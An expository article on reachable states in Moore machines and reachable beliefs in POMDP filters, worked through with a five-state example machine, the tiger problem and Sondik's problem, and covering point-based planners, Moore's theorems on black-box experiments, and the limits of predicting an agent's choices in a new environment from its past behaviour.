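# Reachable states in partially observed agents, and what a history can reveal of a system's potential

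## Agents as state machines, and which states they can reach

An internal state of a system is reachable if some sequence of inputs can bring it about from a given starting state. Engineers use this idea, which belongs to automata theory and control theory, to work out whether a controller can steer a machine into a desired state or keep it out of a dangerous one. Observing a system reveals only part of what it can do, because it runs once, from one starting state and on one stream of inputs, and may enter only a few of its possible states. To learn from the record of that run what else the system could have done, an observer must reason about inputs it never received. For example, if a standby generator goes ten years without a power cut, its record for those years doesn't show whether the engine would start in one.

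This problem arises twice in agent foundations, the study of what it takes for a physical system to have beliefs and goals. An agent usually cannot see the whole state of its environment, nor can an observer usually see all of the agent's.

A Moore machine is about the simplest model that lets one state the problem exactly. It has a set of internal states, an output that depends on the current state alone, and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the input. The name honours Edward F. Moore, who described such machines in 1956 and proved early theorems about experiments on them. Chang (1963), in *Automata and Sequential Machines, A Survey*, wrote the model with a next-state function δ and an output function λ. If xₜ is the state at step t and iₜ is the input that arrives at that step, then

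output at step t = λ(xₜ), and xₜ₊₁ = δ(xₜ, iₜ).

An input can therefore change the output only from the next step on, and a run with n inputs has n + 1 outputs because the starting state also gives one. The machine is deterministic, but Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, use a stochastic version in which δ returns a probability distribution over next states while λ stays deterministic. They consider it general enough to represent the digital computers that control most artificial agents.

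To describe an agent as a state machine, we treat its sensor readings as inputs and its actions as outputs. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, call these two sets together the interface. They add that "action selection" is only a manner of speaking, and that the two functions describe how one system couples to another and changes over time. For an outside observer, the interface consists of the inputs they can see or supply and the outputs they can see, but not the agent's state.

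An observer partly chooses where to draw the interface between an agent and its environment. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) noted that an electrical system usually has a few obvious input terminals, whereas an organism's inputs include every variable whose change directly affects it. An observer who omits some of these variables may conclude that a state is unreachable even though one of the omitted inputs would produce it.

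### The five-state machine

The small machine below has two inputs, a and b, and two outputs, 0 and 1. The last two columns, which follow from the others, show the output after a short test that begins in the state on the left.

| State | Output | Next state on a | Next state on b | Output after a | Output after ba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
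| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The reachable set of state 0 is the set of all states that some input sequence can lead to when the machine starts in state 0. We can find it by starting with {0} and repeatedly adding every state one input away until nothing new turns up. This gives {0, 1}, then {0, 1, 2}, then {0, 1, 2, 3}, and another round adds nothing. The reachable set is also the smallest set that contains state 0 and that no input leads out of.

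Which states the five-state machine can reach depends on where it starts. From state 3 it can reach only state 3, and from state 4 it can reach all five. In a communicating machine (Chang uses the older term "strongly connected"), every state can reach every other, so the reachable set is the same from every start. The five-state machine is not communicating, both because state 3 has no exit and because no other state leads into state 4.

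States 0, 1 and 2 track progress towards one pattern, the consecutive inputs aba. The machine is in state 1 when the latest input could be the first letter of the pattern, in state 2 when the latest two could be its first two letters, and in state 0 when the latest inputs could not begin the pattern. So a machine that starts in state 0 enters state 3 only once its inputs contain aba, and it then stays there. If it starts in state 0 and receives the inputs abbaabb, it passes through states 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 1, 2, 0 and outputs eight zeros. Those seven inputs and eight outputs, in order, are the realised history, meaning the sequence of inputs and outputs that actually occurred.

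Input sequences often miss state 3. Of the 1,024 sequences of length ten, 351 never contain aba, and the table is enough to count them. If p, q and r are the numbers of sequences that leave the machine in states 0, 1 and 2, one more input changes (p, q, r) to (p + r, p + q, q), because the arrows into state 0 come from 0 and 2, those into state 1 come from 0 and 1, and the only arrow into state 2 comes from 1. The empty sequence gives (1, 0, 0), and ten steps later the counts are (114, 151, 86), which add up to 351. The same figure appears in *A005251*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) that counts strings of zeros and ones without the block 010.

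That entry also covers longer runs. At length twenty, 97,229 of the 1,048,576 sequences avoid the pattern, or about 9%, and at length thirty about 2.5% do. If the inputs were random coin flips, the machine would probably reach state 3 before long. But few environments choose inputs at random, and if an environment never sends aba, the machine never reaches state 3, however long the record is.

The history covers one run of the machine. The machine's potential is all the input-output behaviour it would show from any of its states under any inputs. Formally, it is the collection of functions fₓ, one for each state x, where fₓ maps each input sequence to the output the machine gives after that sequence when it starts in x. An unrealised capability is behaviour in the potential that does not occur in the realised history.

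After the inputs abbaabb, the five-state machine has unrealised capabilities, some of which it may never be able to realise. It has not yet output 1, though the inputs aba would make it do so at any time. It has also never gone from an output of 1 back to 0. This drop is part of the machine's potential because state 4 produces it on input a. No other state can produce it, since state 3 outputs 1 forever. A machine that began in state 0 cannot reach state 4, so no inputs can make it produce the drop.

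Two states x and y are indistinguishable when fₓ and f_y are the same function, meaning that the states give the same outputs under every input sequence. The current output, the output after a and the output after ba are enough to distinguish all five states here. In that order, the outputs are 000 for state 0, 001 for state 1, 010 for state 2, 111 for state 3 and 100 for state 4. But an observer can run all three tests on a state only by putting the machine in that state more than once, because each test may change the state.

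### Why a state leaves no trace

When a record shows no sign of a state, any of four different facts about that state could be true. These can look alike from outside, so an observer without the table may be unable to tell which one holds.

An agent may have a state that no input leads to. From state 0, for example, no input sequence ends in state 4, because the only arrow into state 4 starts at state 4. Some definitions exclude this case. Chang describes a class of two-symbol automata, due to C. Y. Lee, whose initial state must be able to reach every other state. To meet Lee's condition, we would have to remove state 4 from a machine that starts in state 0. Removing it would not change any output obtainable from that start, but it would shrink the machine's potential.

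A state can also be missing from a history because the needed input never came. State 3 is reachable throughout the run on abbaabb. After ab, and again after abbaab, an input of a would take the machine there, but both times the next input is b.

A state can also occur unnoticed because its output matches another state's. The same run enters state 2 twice, and each time the output is 0, as it would be in state 0 or state 1. Giving the input a next would distinguish state 2 from the other two, because a produces a 1 in state 2 and a 0 in the others. But no test can distinguish two states that produce the same outputs for every sequence of inputs. For example, suppose we add a sixth state that copies state 0, so that it outputs 0, moves to state 1 on a, and stays where it is on b. If we redirect the b-arrow of state 2 to this copy, the run on abbaabb enters the copy twice, but the outputs on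 this and every other run are unchanged.

Finally, the system may have left the state for good. If the machine starts in state 4 and receives bba, it outputs 1, 1, 1, 0. No later input can return it to state 4, so a record that begins after the a will contain no sign of that state. The arrows around state 4 are the same ones that made it unreachable from state 0, but this time state 4 did occur, and a record that went back far enough would include its output.

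Ashby called states of this sort inaccessible. His example is a box with four states, f, g, h and j, and two inputs, neither of which leads to g from any state. Once the box has left g, the experimenter can no longer explore or retest the transitions from it. Ashby's dramatic case is a new type of enemy mine that explodes under investigation. He wrote that essentially the same thing happens in experiments on an organism that learns, since nothing simple returns it to its untrained state. Psychologists get round this by taking a new individual, which works because they are usually studying the species. An experimenter with only one system must keep to states that remain freely accessible (f, h and j in the example) or find additional inputs that might lead back to g.

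### The environment's state and the agent's state

An agent's inputs come from its environment, which has states of its own. Virgo and colleagues model the environment as a second machine that receives the agent's action and returns a sensor value. Together, the two machines form a closed system in which each combined state has exactly one successor.

Suppose an environment repeats the inputs a, b, b regardless of what the five-state machine does. It needs three states to keep its place in the pattern, so the environment and machine together have fifteen combined states. If the machine starts in state 0 when the environment is about to send a, the pair cycles through three of those combined states forever. State 3 is still in the reachable set of state 0 because some input sequence leads there, although this environment never sends one.

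Most environments of interest are less regular, and the agent sees them only in part. The usual model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, define it over a set of environment states, a set of actions and a set of observations, which they take to be finite for simplicity. At step t the environment is in state Sₜ and the agent takes action Aₜ. The environment then moves to a new state and emits a new observation, with probability

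P(Sₜ₊₁, Yₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Aₜ).

Each step also yields a reward r(Sₜ, Aₜ), and the task is to make the expected total as large as possible, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1 at every step. A probability distribution over the first state S₁ completes the model. The agent never sees Sₜ. It can use only its history of observations and actions,

Hₜ = (Y₁, A₁, Y₂, …, Aₜ₋₁, Yₜ),

and this grows with every step.

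The agent's action is the environment's input, and the environment's output is the observation that the agent takes as input. This reversal can confuse a reader who moves from automata theory to POMDPs. Ashby asked readers in an exercise whether they agreed that an organism's muscles are the input to its environment and its sense organs are the environment's output.

A belief state condenses the history into a probability distribution over the environment's states:

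βₜ(s) = P(Sₜ = s | Hₜ), for every environment state s.

Suppose a robot is equally likely to be in the north room or the south room of a building. Its light sensor reads "bright" four times in five in the south room and one time in five in the north. After a single "bright" reading, Bayes' rule puts the probability of the south room at 4/5. This calculation requires the sensor's error rates. Sinha and Mahajan point out that a belief state in general depends on a model of the environment, so an agent that has not yet learned the model cannot compute its belief state.

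They therefore also consider agents that keep some other summary of the past. An agent state Zₜ changes by a fixed rule,

Zₜ₊₁ = φ(Zₜ, Yₜ₊₁, Aₜ),

and the agent acts on Zₜ alone. If a fixed function π picks the action, so that Aₜ = π(Zₜ), then Zₜ and the incoming observation are enough to determine Zₜ₊₁, and the agent is a Moore machine with observations as inputs and actions as outputs. Its state might be the last few observations and actions, or the state of a finite automaton, or the belief state itself.

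The environment's state Sₜ is hidden from the agent, which has to estimate it. The agent's state Zₜ is hidden from an outside observer, who has to estimate it. An observer who sees the whole interface works from the same observations and actions that make up the agent's own history. Biehl and Virgo likewise use separate letters for the machine's internal states and for the hidden states that its beliefs concern. Sₜ and Zₜ are easiest to confuse when Zₜ is a belief state, because the agent's state is then a distribution over the environment's states. A technician who watches the building on a ceiling camera can see which room the robot is in without knowing that its memory holds the number 4/5, and that number does not determine which room the robot is in.

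## The beliefs a POMDP filter can reach

The robot's belief rose from 1/2 to 4/5 when the sensor read "bright". A second reading would change it again, and the old belief and the new reading together determine the new belief. So an agent that starts from one belief can reach only some other beliefs, much as a Moore machine that starts in one state can reach only some of its states.

### The update

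Suppose an agent with belief b takes action a and then receives observation y. It first gives each possible new state s′ a weight, which is the probability of arriving in s′ and producing y:

w(s′) = Σₛ P(s′, y | s, a) b(s).

It then divides by W, the sum of all the weights, so that the new belief b′ adds up to 1:

b′(s′) = w(s′) / W.

W is the probability the agent's model gave to y before y arrived. A filter is a procedure that repeats this update after every action and observation.

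Kaelbling et al. (1998) illustrate the update with a corridor of four squares, the third of which is the goal. The agent can tell when it is on the goal but cannot tell the other squares apart. Each step goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction with probability 0.1, and an agent that walks into an end wall stays where it is. Suppose the agent starts with probability 1/3 on each of squares 1, 2 and 4 and steps east. Before it observes anything, the four squares have probabilities 0.067, 0.3, 0.333 and 0.3. If it then doesn't see the goal, the third probability becomes zero, and dividing the other three by their sum, 0.667, gives (0.1, 0.45, 0, 0.45). If it steps east again and still doesn't see the goal, the probabilities become (0.1, 0.164, 0, 0.736).

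To make the second update, the agent needed only the belief from the first. Kaelbling et al. point out that, in general, once an agent has computed its belief correctly, no further detail of its past would improve its estimate of the state or raise its expected reward. The belief can therefore serve as the agent's whole memory, and we can ask which beliefs are reachable just as we asked which states are.

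### Reachable beliefs

*Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) defines the update only for observations that are possible from b after action a, because the update needs W to be positive. The reachable beliefs R(b₀) are those that some finite sequence of actions and possible observations produces from a starting belief b₀. They form a tree with b₀ at the root and one branch for each pair of an action and an observation that can follow it.

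With |A| actions and |O| observations, the tree has at most (|A||O|)ⁿ beliefs at depth n. We can list them depth by depth, so R(b₀) is countable. The set of all beliefs is uncountable even with two hidden states, because a belief can give the first state any probability from 0 to 1. Almost every belief is therefore unreachable from any given starting belief.

If the agent follows a fixed policy π, the tree branches only on observations, and the reachable set shrinks to a subset Rπ(b₀). Bonet (2009), in *Deterministic POMDPs Revisited*, observes that an optimal policy need only specify actions for the beliefs the agent could reach by following it. Its choices at other beliefs have no effect when the agent starts from b₀.

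### The tiger problem

In a standard example from Kaelbling et al., an agent stands before two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. The agent receives 10 for opening the door with the reward, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for listening. When it listens, it hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. Listening doesn't move the tiger. After the agent opens a door, the problem restarts, and the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door.

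Let p be the probability that the tiger is on the left. Hearing it on the left multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by 0.85/0.15 = 17/3, and hearing it on the right divides them by the same number. An agent that starts at p = 0.5 has odds of 1, so only the difference d between the two counts matters:

p = 17ᵈ / (17ᵈ + 3ᵈ).

| Times heard on the left minus times heard on the right | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
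|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the tiger is on the left | 0.005 | 0.030 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.970 | 0.995 |

The sequence approaches 0 and 1 but never reaches them, and opening a door returns the belief to 0.5. The belief 0.6 never occurs because it would need odds of 3/2, and the odds go from 1 when d = 0 to 17/3 when d = 1.

Under the optimal policy that Kaelbling et al. computed, the agent listens until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, then opens the opposite door. With a single decision left, opening a door beats listening only if the agent is at least 90% sure, which takes a difference of two. An agent that starts at 0.5 and follows this policy therefore reaches only five beliefs: 0.030, 0.15, 0.5, 0.85 and 0.970. The belief 0.995 is in R(0.5), but the agent opens a door before reaching it. Kaelbling et al. draw the policy as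 a graph with one node for each range of beliefs, and trim the nodes that an agent starting at 0.5 never visits. If hearing is only 65% accurate, the agent needs a difference of five, and by the same count it reaches eleven beliefs.

An agent could start with a belief of 0.6, perhaps because someone gave it a hint. Hearing the tiger once on each side would bring it back to 0.6. But opening a door would reset its belief to 0.5, and it could never reach 0.6 again, just as the five-state machine can't return to state 4.

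Suppose two agents follow the same policy except at a belief of 0.6, where one listens and the other opens a door. If both start at 0.5, they never reach 0.6, so they always choose the same actions after the same observations. Their potential differs, but no history starting from 0.5 can reveal the difference.

### Sondik's two-state problem

In the tiger problem, the reachable beliefs depend heavily on the start. For a problem where the start soon stops mattering, we can turn to an example from Sondik's *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon* (1978), which Biehl and Virgo rebuilt as a Moore machine. It has two hidden states, two actions and two signals:

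| Probability | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Moving from state 1 to state 1 | 1/5 | 1/2 |
| Moving from state 2 to state 1 | 1/2 | 2/5 |
| Signal 1 if the new state is 1 | 1/5 | 9/10 |
| Signal 1 if the new state is 2 | 3/5 | 2/5 |

Let m be the probability of state 1. After action 1, the new state is 1 with probability m/5 + (1 − m)/2 = (5 − 3m)/10, and 2 with probability (5 + 3m)/10. If signal 1 follows, we multiply these by 1/5 and 3/5, then divide the first product by the sum of the two. The updated probability of state 1 is therefore (5 − 3m)/(20 + 6m). The other three formulas follow in the same way.

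The optimal policy takes action 1 when m is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. Each formula only rises or only falls as m grows, so the two ends of a range of old beliefs give the two ends of the range of new ones. Starting from the whole range from 0 to 1, we get:

| Belief before | Action | Signal | New belief | Range of new beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1188 | 1 | 1 | (5 − 3m)/(20 + 6m) | 0.2242 to 0.2500 |
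| 0 to 0.1188 | 1 | 2 | (10 − 6m)/(15 − 3m) | 0.6342 to 0.6667 |
| 0.1188 to 1 | 2 | 1 | (36 + 9m)/(60 + 5m) | 0.6118 to 0.6923 |
| 0.1188 to 1 | 2 | 2 | (4 + m)/(40 − 5m) | 0.1045 to 0.1429 |

The range in the second row lies inside the one in the third, so three intervals remain. Their lengths add up to 0.1447, so after one step the agent's belief lies within about 14.5% of the range from 0 to 1, whatever its starting belief was.

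For the second step, we apply the formulas to these three intervals. The lowest one contains the switching point 0.1188, so we first cut it in two there:

| Belief after one step | Action | Range after signal 1 | Range after signal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1045 to 0.1188 | 1 | 0.2242 to 0.2272 | 0.6342 to 0.6382 |
| 0.1188 to 0.1429 | 2 | 0.6118 to 0.6141 | 0.1045 to 0.1055 |
| 0.2242 to 0.2500 | 2 | 0.6220 to 0.6245 | 0.1086 to 0.1097 |
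| 0.6118 to 0.6923 | 2 | 0.6582 to 0.6655 | 0.1248 to 0.1284 |

These eight intervals don't overlap, and together they cover about 2.5% of the range. The total keeps shrinking because each interval produces two whose combined length is less than half its own. The 2.5% includes beliefs reached from every possible start. From a single start, at most four beliefs are possible after two steps.

None of the eight intervals contains 0.1188. The nearest two end at 0.1097 and begin at 0.1248, so the rounding in 0.1188 makes no difference. From the second step on, the agent therefore never comes close to the belief at which its action changes. Sondik called policies with this property finitely transient, and an agent can carry them out with a finite memory. Here three memory states are enough. We can call the belief "low" if it is below 0.1188, "high" if it is above 0.6 and "middle" if it lies between:

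| State | Action | Next state on signal 1 | Next state on signal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | Middle | High |
| Middle | 2 | High | Low |
| High | 2 | High | Middle |

This is a three-state Moore machine. After the second step, it takes the same actions as an agent that stores m to any number of decimal places, so an observer who saw only signals and actions could not tell the two apart.

### How planners use reachability

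Planning for a POMDP means finding a policy with a high expected reward, and planners save most of their effort by ignoring beliefs that won't arise. *SARSOP* (Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee, 2008) reports that some early algorithms sampled the whole belief space, for instance on a uniform grid. This soon becomes impractical because the space has about as many dimensions as there are hidden states, or about a hundred for a robot on a floor of ten by ten squares. Point-based value iteration (PBVI), introduced in 2003, instead estimates values at a limited set of belief points chosen by simulating the agent's progress.

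PBVI's main demonstration was Tag, a problem with 870 hidden states in which a robot chases a moving target through 29 grid cells. Tag was considered a hard test, yet within two years another point-based algorithm had solved it approximately in under a minute. In *What Makes Some POMDP Problems Easy to Approximate?*, Hsu, Lee and Rong set out to explain such results. They sampled many reachable beliefs and found that they spread over at least 860 of the 870 dimensions, so low dimensionality does not explain the speed. Countability does not explain it either, since a countable set can still come close to every point of a large space.

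They proposed the covering number instead. The δ-covering number of a set of beliefs is the smallest number of points such that every belief in the set lies within distance δ of one of them, where the distance between two beliefs is the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities. In the tiger problem, R(0.5) is infinite, but its covering number at δ = 0.1 is only 5. The beliefs 0.15, 0.5 and 0.85 need a point each, one point covers all beliefs from 0.970 up, and another covers all beliefs from 0.030 down.

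If rewards never exceed Rmax in size and the discount factor is γ, the optimal values of two beliefs within δ of each other differ by at most δRmax/(1 − γ). Hsu and colleagues used this fact in an algorithm that explores the tree of beliefs reachable from b₀. When the algorithm comes within δ of a belief whose value it has already estimated at the same depth, it reuses that value instead of searching further. It can also stop at a fixed depth, because discounting makes later rewards negligible. For fixed numbers of states, actions and observations, the time needed to estimate the value of b₀ to within ε grows roughly with the square of the covering number of R(b₀) at radius (1 − γ)²ε/(4γRmax).

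In Tag, the robot always knows its own position, so until it tags the target, each belief lies in one of 29 subspaces with 29 dimensions each. After that, only 29 beliefs are possible. The covering number is therefore at most 30·(30/δ)³⁰. At δ = 0.1 this bound is about 10⁷⁶, while the same method applied to all 870 dimensions gives about 10³⁴²⁷. The comparison suggests why Tag is easier than its number of states implies, but a bound of 10⁷⁶ can't by itself explain how Tag can be solved in under a minute.

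In the tiger problem, an optimal policy reaches only five of infinitely many beliefs. A planner might do better by considering only the beliefs reachable under an optimal policy, R*(b₀). But Hsu and colleagues proved that estimating the value of b₀ to within a fixed percentage is NP-hard even when R*(b₀) has a small covering number, so no efficient method works for all such problems unless P = NP. Their proof turns the classic hard problem of finding a closed route that visits every point of a network exactly once into a search for a hidden target. The best search passes through only a few beliefs, but a planner must find the route to know which ones.

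The difficulty disappears if the planner is given a proper cover of R*(b₀), which is a set of beliefs in R*(b₀) such that every belief in R*(b₀) is within δ of at least one of them. The planner then estimates values only at those points and rejects any action that could lead more than δ away from all of them, because such an action can't be optimal. Hsu and colleagues showed that this takes time polynomial in the size of the cover.

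No one has such a cover in advance, so Kurniawati and colleagues designed SARSOP to approximate one. It keeps an upper and a lower bound on the optimal value at each belief it samples. Starting from b₀, it repeatedly follows the action with the highest upper bound and the observation that contributes most to the uncertainty about b₀'s value, and it discards branches that are suboptimal according to the bounds. In most of their simulated robot tasks, it was substantially faster than one of the best earlier algorithms. But as Hsu and colleagues note, point-based algorithms like SARSOP strictly compute a policy only for the beliefs reachable from b₀, so good choices aren't guaranteed if the agent starts from a belief outside that set.

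These guarantees also depend on discounting. A planner that maximises the probability of reaching some target state, however late, can't safely cut off the tree at a fixed depth. Fijalkow and colleagues cite a 2003 theorem of Madani, Hanks and Condon that no algorithm can approximate this probability for every POMDP, even with a permitted error of 1/3. Fijalkow and colleagues' own algorithm achieves any desired accuracy for "posterior-deterministic" POMDPs, where the current state, the action and the next observation together determine the next state. Once an agent in such a POMDP knows the state, it knows it from then on, although infinitely many beliefs may still be reachable. The class includes a version of the tiger problem that ends when a door opens.

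### When only finitely many beliefs are reachable

In a deterministic POMDP, the state and the action determine both the next state and the observation, so all the uncertainty comes from the initial belief. *A Finite-State Controller Based Offline Solver for Deterministic POMDPs* (2025) notes that if the agent ever learns the exact state, the remaining problem is a deterministic shortest-path problem. Bonet's examples of deterministic POMDPs include Mastermind and the puzzle of finding a counterfeit coin with a pair of scales.

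In *Algorithms for Sequential Decision Making*, Littman (1996) represented each reachable belief in a deterministic POMDP by a table. For every possible initial state, the table records the current state it would have led to, or a blank if the observations have ruled that initial state out. To find the current probability of a state, we add up the initial probabilities of the initial states that lead to it, then divide by the total for all initial states that haven't been ruled out. The table has |S| entries with |S| + 1 possible values each, so at most (|S| + 1)^|S| beliefs are reachable from a given initial belief. This limit doesn't hold when there is noise. In the tiger problem, for example, nothing moves while the agent listens, but repeated imperfect observations can keep shifting the odds to new values.

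For a small example, we can let the five-state machine be the environment, so that the agent chooses the inputs a and b and sees the outputs. Littman's bound is 6⁵ = 7,776. If the agent starts with probability 1/5 on each state and has not yet seen an output, the update yields only nine beliefs. They are the initial one, certainty of state 0, 1, 2 or 3, and these four mixtures:

- 1/3 on state 0 and 2/3 on state 1
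- 2/3 on state 0 and 1/3 on state 2
- 1/3 on state 0 and 2/3 on state 2
- 1/2 on state 3 and 1/2 on state 4

The agent can never become certain that the machine is in state 4. If it chooses b and sees a 1, the machine is in state 3 or state 4, and repeating b produces more 1's in either case. Choosing a would distinguish the two states, because a machine in state 4 then outputs 0, but the same input moves it to state 0.

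### What the filter cannot repair

A filter can often recover from a poor initial belief. Suppose the tiger is on the left but the agent starts with p = 0.01. Once the agent has heard the tiger on the left three more times than on the right, p is about 0.65. In Sondik's problem, if two observers start with different beliefs but see the same actions and signals, the distance between their beliefs shrinks by more than half at each step.

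Control theorists call this kind of recovery filter stability. In *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control*, Kara and Yüksel review conditions under which a filter with the wrong initial belief converges to the correctly initialized filter. Their results assume that the filter's initial belief gives positive probability to every set of states that has positive probability under the true initial distribution. They therefore cover an agent that initially gives a state probability 0.01 when it should have given it 0.5, but not an agent that gives it 0.

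If the agent in the tiger problem starts with p = 0, its odds are zero, and multiplying them by 17/3 any number of times leaves zero, so listening never changes its belief. Only opening a door can change it, since the tiger may then move to the left. In the corridor, the goal also had probability zero at first, but it would have had probability 1 as soon as the agent saw it, because a step from square 2 leads there. So a state's probability stays at zero forever only if no sequence of moves leads to it from any state with positive probability. In a related lemma, Fijalkow and colleagues prove that the set of states with positive probability after a given history depends only on which states had positive probability at the start, not on how much each had.

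In the five-state machine, no other state leads into state 4, so an agent that gives state 4 probability zero at the start always will. Suppose the machine is in state 4 and the agent keeps choosing b. Every output is 1, and after the first output the agent is wrongly certain that the machine is in state 3. The outputs from b never contradict this belief. If the agent then chooses a, the output is 0. State 3 never produces a 0, so W is zero and the update is undefined.

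The same breakdown can occur when the model is missing a state. A modeller might see many runs of the machine from state 0, none containing aba, and build a model with only states 0, 1 and 2. In this model, input a leads from state 2 back to state 1, and every output is 0. The model assigns probability 1 to each of the eight outputs on the run abbaabb, so that run does not reveal the missing state. But after aba the real machine outputs 1, which has probability zero in the model, and the filter has to divide zero by zero.

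A programmer can keep the filter running by adopting a convention for undefined updates, such as leaving the belief unchanged, which Biehl and Virgo suggest in a footnote. Here the belief would stay at state 2 forever, because the real machine keeps producing 1's and every later update is also undefined. The programmer could instead give a 1 a small probability ε in every state. This makes W positive, but a 1 is then equally likely in each state, so observing it doesn't help the agent infer which state it is in. The model would keep assigning probability ε to an output that arrives every time. Correct predictions need a new state, and adding one requires learning a model from data, which the update doesn't do.

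An unreachable belief is a much milder limitation than a state missing from the model. In the tiger problem, the model includes both positions of the tiger, and an agent that can never hold the belief 0.6 lacks no information as a result. An agent with the full five-state model can't become certain of state 4, but it can still give state 4 probability 1/2 and take that into account when choosing its actions. An agent whose model lacks state 3 can't do this for state 3, whatever belief it starts from and however long it observes, because none of its beliefs includes a probability for that state.

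## The view that a history never settles what a system can do

A modeller who sees only runs without aba may build a model that lacks state 3, and can never discover the mistake from those runs. For any finite record, there are systems that would have produced the same record but differ in what they can do, so on one view no amount of data is enough to rule out such mistakes. Moore gave this view its mathematical basis in his 1956 paper, "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines".

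### Moore's theorems

Moore imagined an experimenter who sends inputs to a machine and reads its outputs but can't look inside. A simple experiment uses one copy of the machine, while a multiple experiment uses several copies that start in the same state, so the experimenter can try a different input sequence on each.

Moore's second theorem states that for any machine S and any multiple experiment on it, "there exist other machines experimentally distinguishable from S" for which the experiment would have had the same outcome (quoted in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem*, 2012).

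Adding a copy of state 0 to the five-state machine changes its table without changing any output, so no record can determine the table exactly. *Building the Observer into the System* (2014) gives Moore's theorem in roughly this form, as a proof that finite observations can't determine the table of a black box. Moore's own wording is stronger, because his other machines are "experimentally distinguishable" from S, which means they would behave differently from S in some further test.

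Moore starts with an experiment and then finds a machine that it fails to rule out. A longer experiment can rule out that machine, although it will miss others. Moore did not prove that there is a machine that no experiment can rule out.

We can construct such a machine by making it match the history and differ afterward. On the inputs abbaabb, the five-state machine outputs eight zeros. A second machine has nine states in a row, and every input moves it to the next state until it reaches the ninth, which has no exit. The first eight states output 0 and the ninth outputs 1. This machine also outputs eight zeros on abbaabb, but an eighth input, whether a or b, makes it output 1, while the five-state machine outputs 0.

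An experimenter with a second copy could expose the nine-state machine sooner by trying aba. To match the five-state machine on every run of up to seven inputs, we need a machine that tracks both the state the five-state machine would be in and the number of inputs so far. Four reachable states and eight possible counts, from 0 to 7, make 32 combinations, each with the same output as the corresponding state of the five-state machine. The eighth input leads to a 33rd state, which outputs 1 forever. The two machines agree on all 128 sequences of seven inputs, but after eight b's the five-state machine outputs 0 and the larger one outputs 1.

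The same method works for any machine and any finite experiment, since the count only has to reach the length of the longest run. But the new machine needs more states as the experiment gets longer, so an observer who knows a limit on the number of hidden states can eventually rule out all such machines. Without a limit, *Building the Observer into the System* points out, the next output could be a complete surprise. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* argues that this challenges the assumption that a system has only the degrees of freedom that experiments have found so far, but not the practical methods of science.

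Moore's first theorem is that some machines have a starting state that no simple experiment can determine, even though any two of their states can be distinguished. The five-state machine is an example. Suppose its first output is 0, so that it started in state 0, 1 or 2. If the experimenter sends a, states 0 and 1 both lead to state 1, and no later test can show which of them the machine came from. If the experimenter sends b, the same happens to states 0 and 2. So even an observer who has the full table may be unable to work out where a run began.

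### A posterior that doesn't move

Moore proved that other machines remain possible, but an observer may also want to know how probable they are. Suppose the observer considers two hypotheses and gives each a prior probability of 0.5. One is the five-state machine started in state 0, and the other is a machine that always outputs 0. After a record h, Bayes' rule gives

P(five-state | h) = 0.5 · P(h | five-state) / [0.5 · P(h | five-state) + 0.5 · P(h | always 0)].

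As long as the inputs don't contain aba, both machines output only zeros, so each gives the recorded outputs a probability of 1. The posterior therefore stays equal to the prior, whether that was 0.5 or 0.9, after ten inputs or a million. Once aba arrives, the next output moves the posterior to 1 or 0.

Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if the other made it less likely, and here both predicted every zero. Even a million zeros are therefore no reason to prefer the hypothesis that the machine always outputs 0. The choice of inputs matters far more than the length of the record. Twenty inputs chosen by coin flips would probably settle the question, since only about 9% of sequences that long lack aba.

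The calculation also assumes that whoever sends the inputs knows no more about the machine than the observer does. Suppose instead that an engineer sends random inputs but avoids aba if the machine is the five-state one. A record of twenty inputs without aba would then favour the five-state machine by about eleven to one.

### Predicting a competent agent

An observer who knows a system's goal and that it is a competent agent has more information than its past outputs alone. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much this information helps when the agent enters a new environment.

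Bellot and colleagues represent the agent's beliefs as a structural causal model. This gives each variable as a function of other variables and hidden factors, so it implies what would happen if someone forced a variable to a particular value. The agent chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to its own model, which the observer can't see. But the observer knows the probability of every outcome under every decision in the training environment, which amounts to having unlimited data. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions in the training environment are correct.

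The agent is weakly predictable in a new environment if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

In the main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. There are five equally common types of patient, and a blood-pressure variable Z is 1 for two of them and 0 for the rest. A hospital wants to use the system for patients who take a second drug that sets Z to 1. The table shows outcomes for each type, where 1 is good and 0 is bad. The last two columns come from two causal models that the system might have learned.

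| Patient type | Usual Z | Usual outcome (treatment 0, treatment 1) | Model A with Z set to 1 | Model B with Z set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Both models fit everything the observer knows about ordinary patients, but if Z were set to 1, a system with model A would choose treatment 1 and a system with model B would choose treatment 0.

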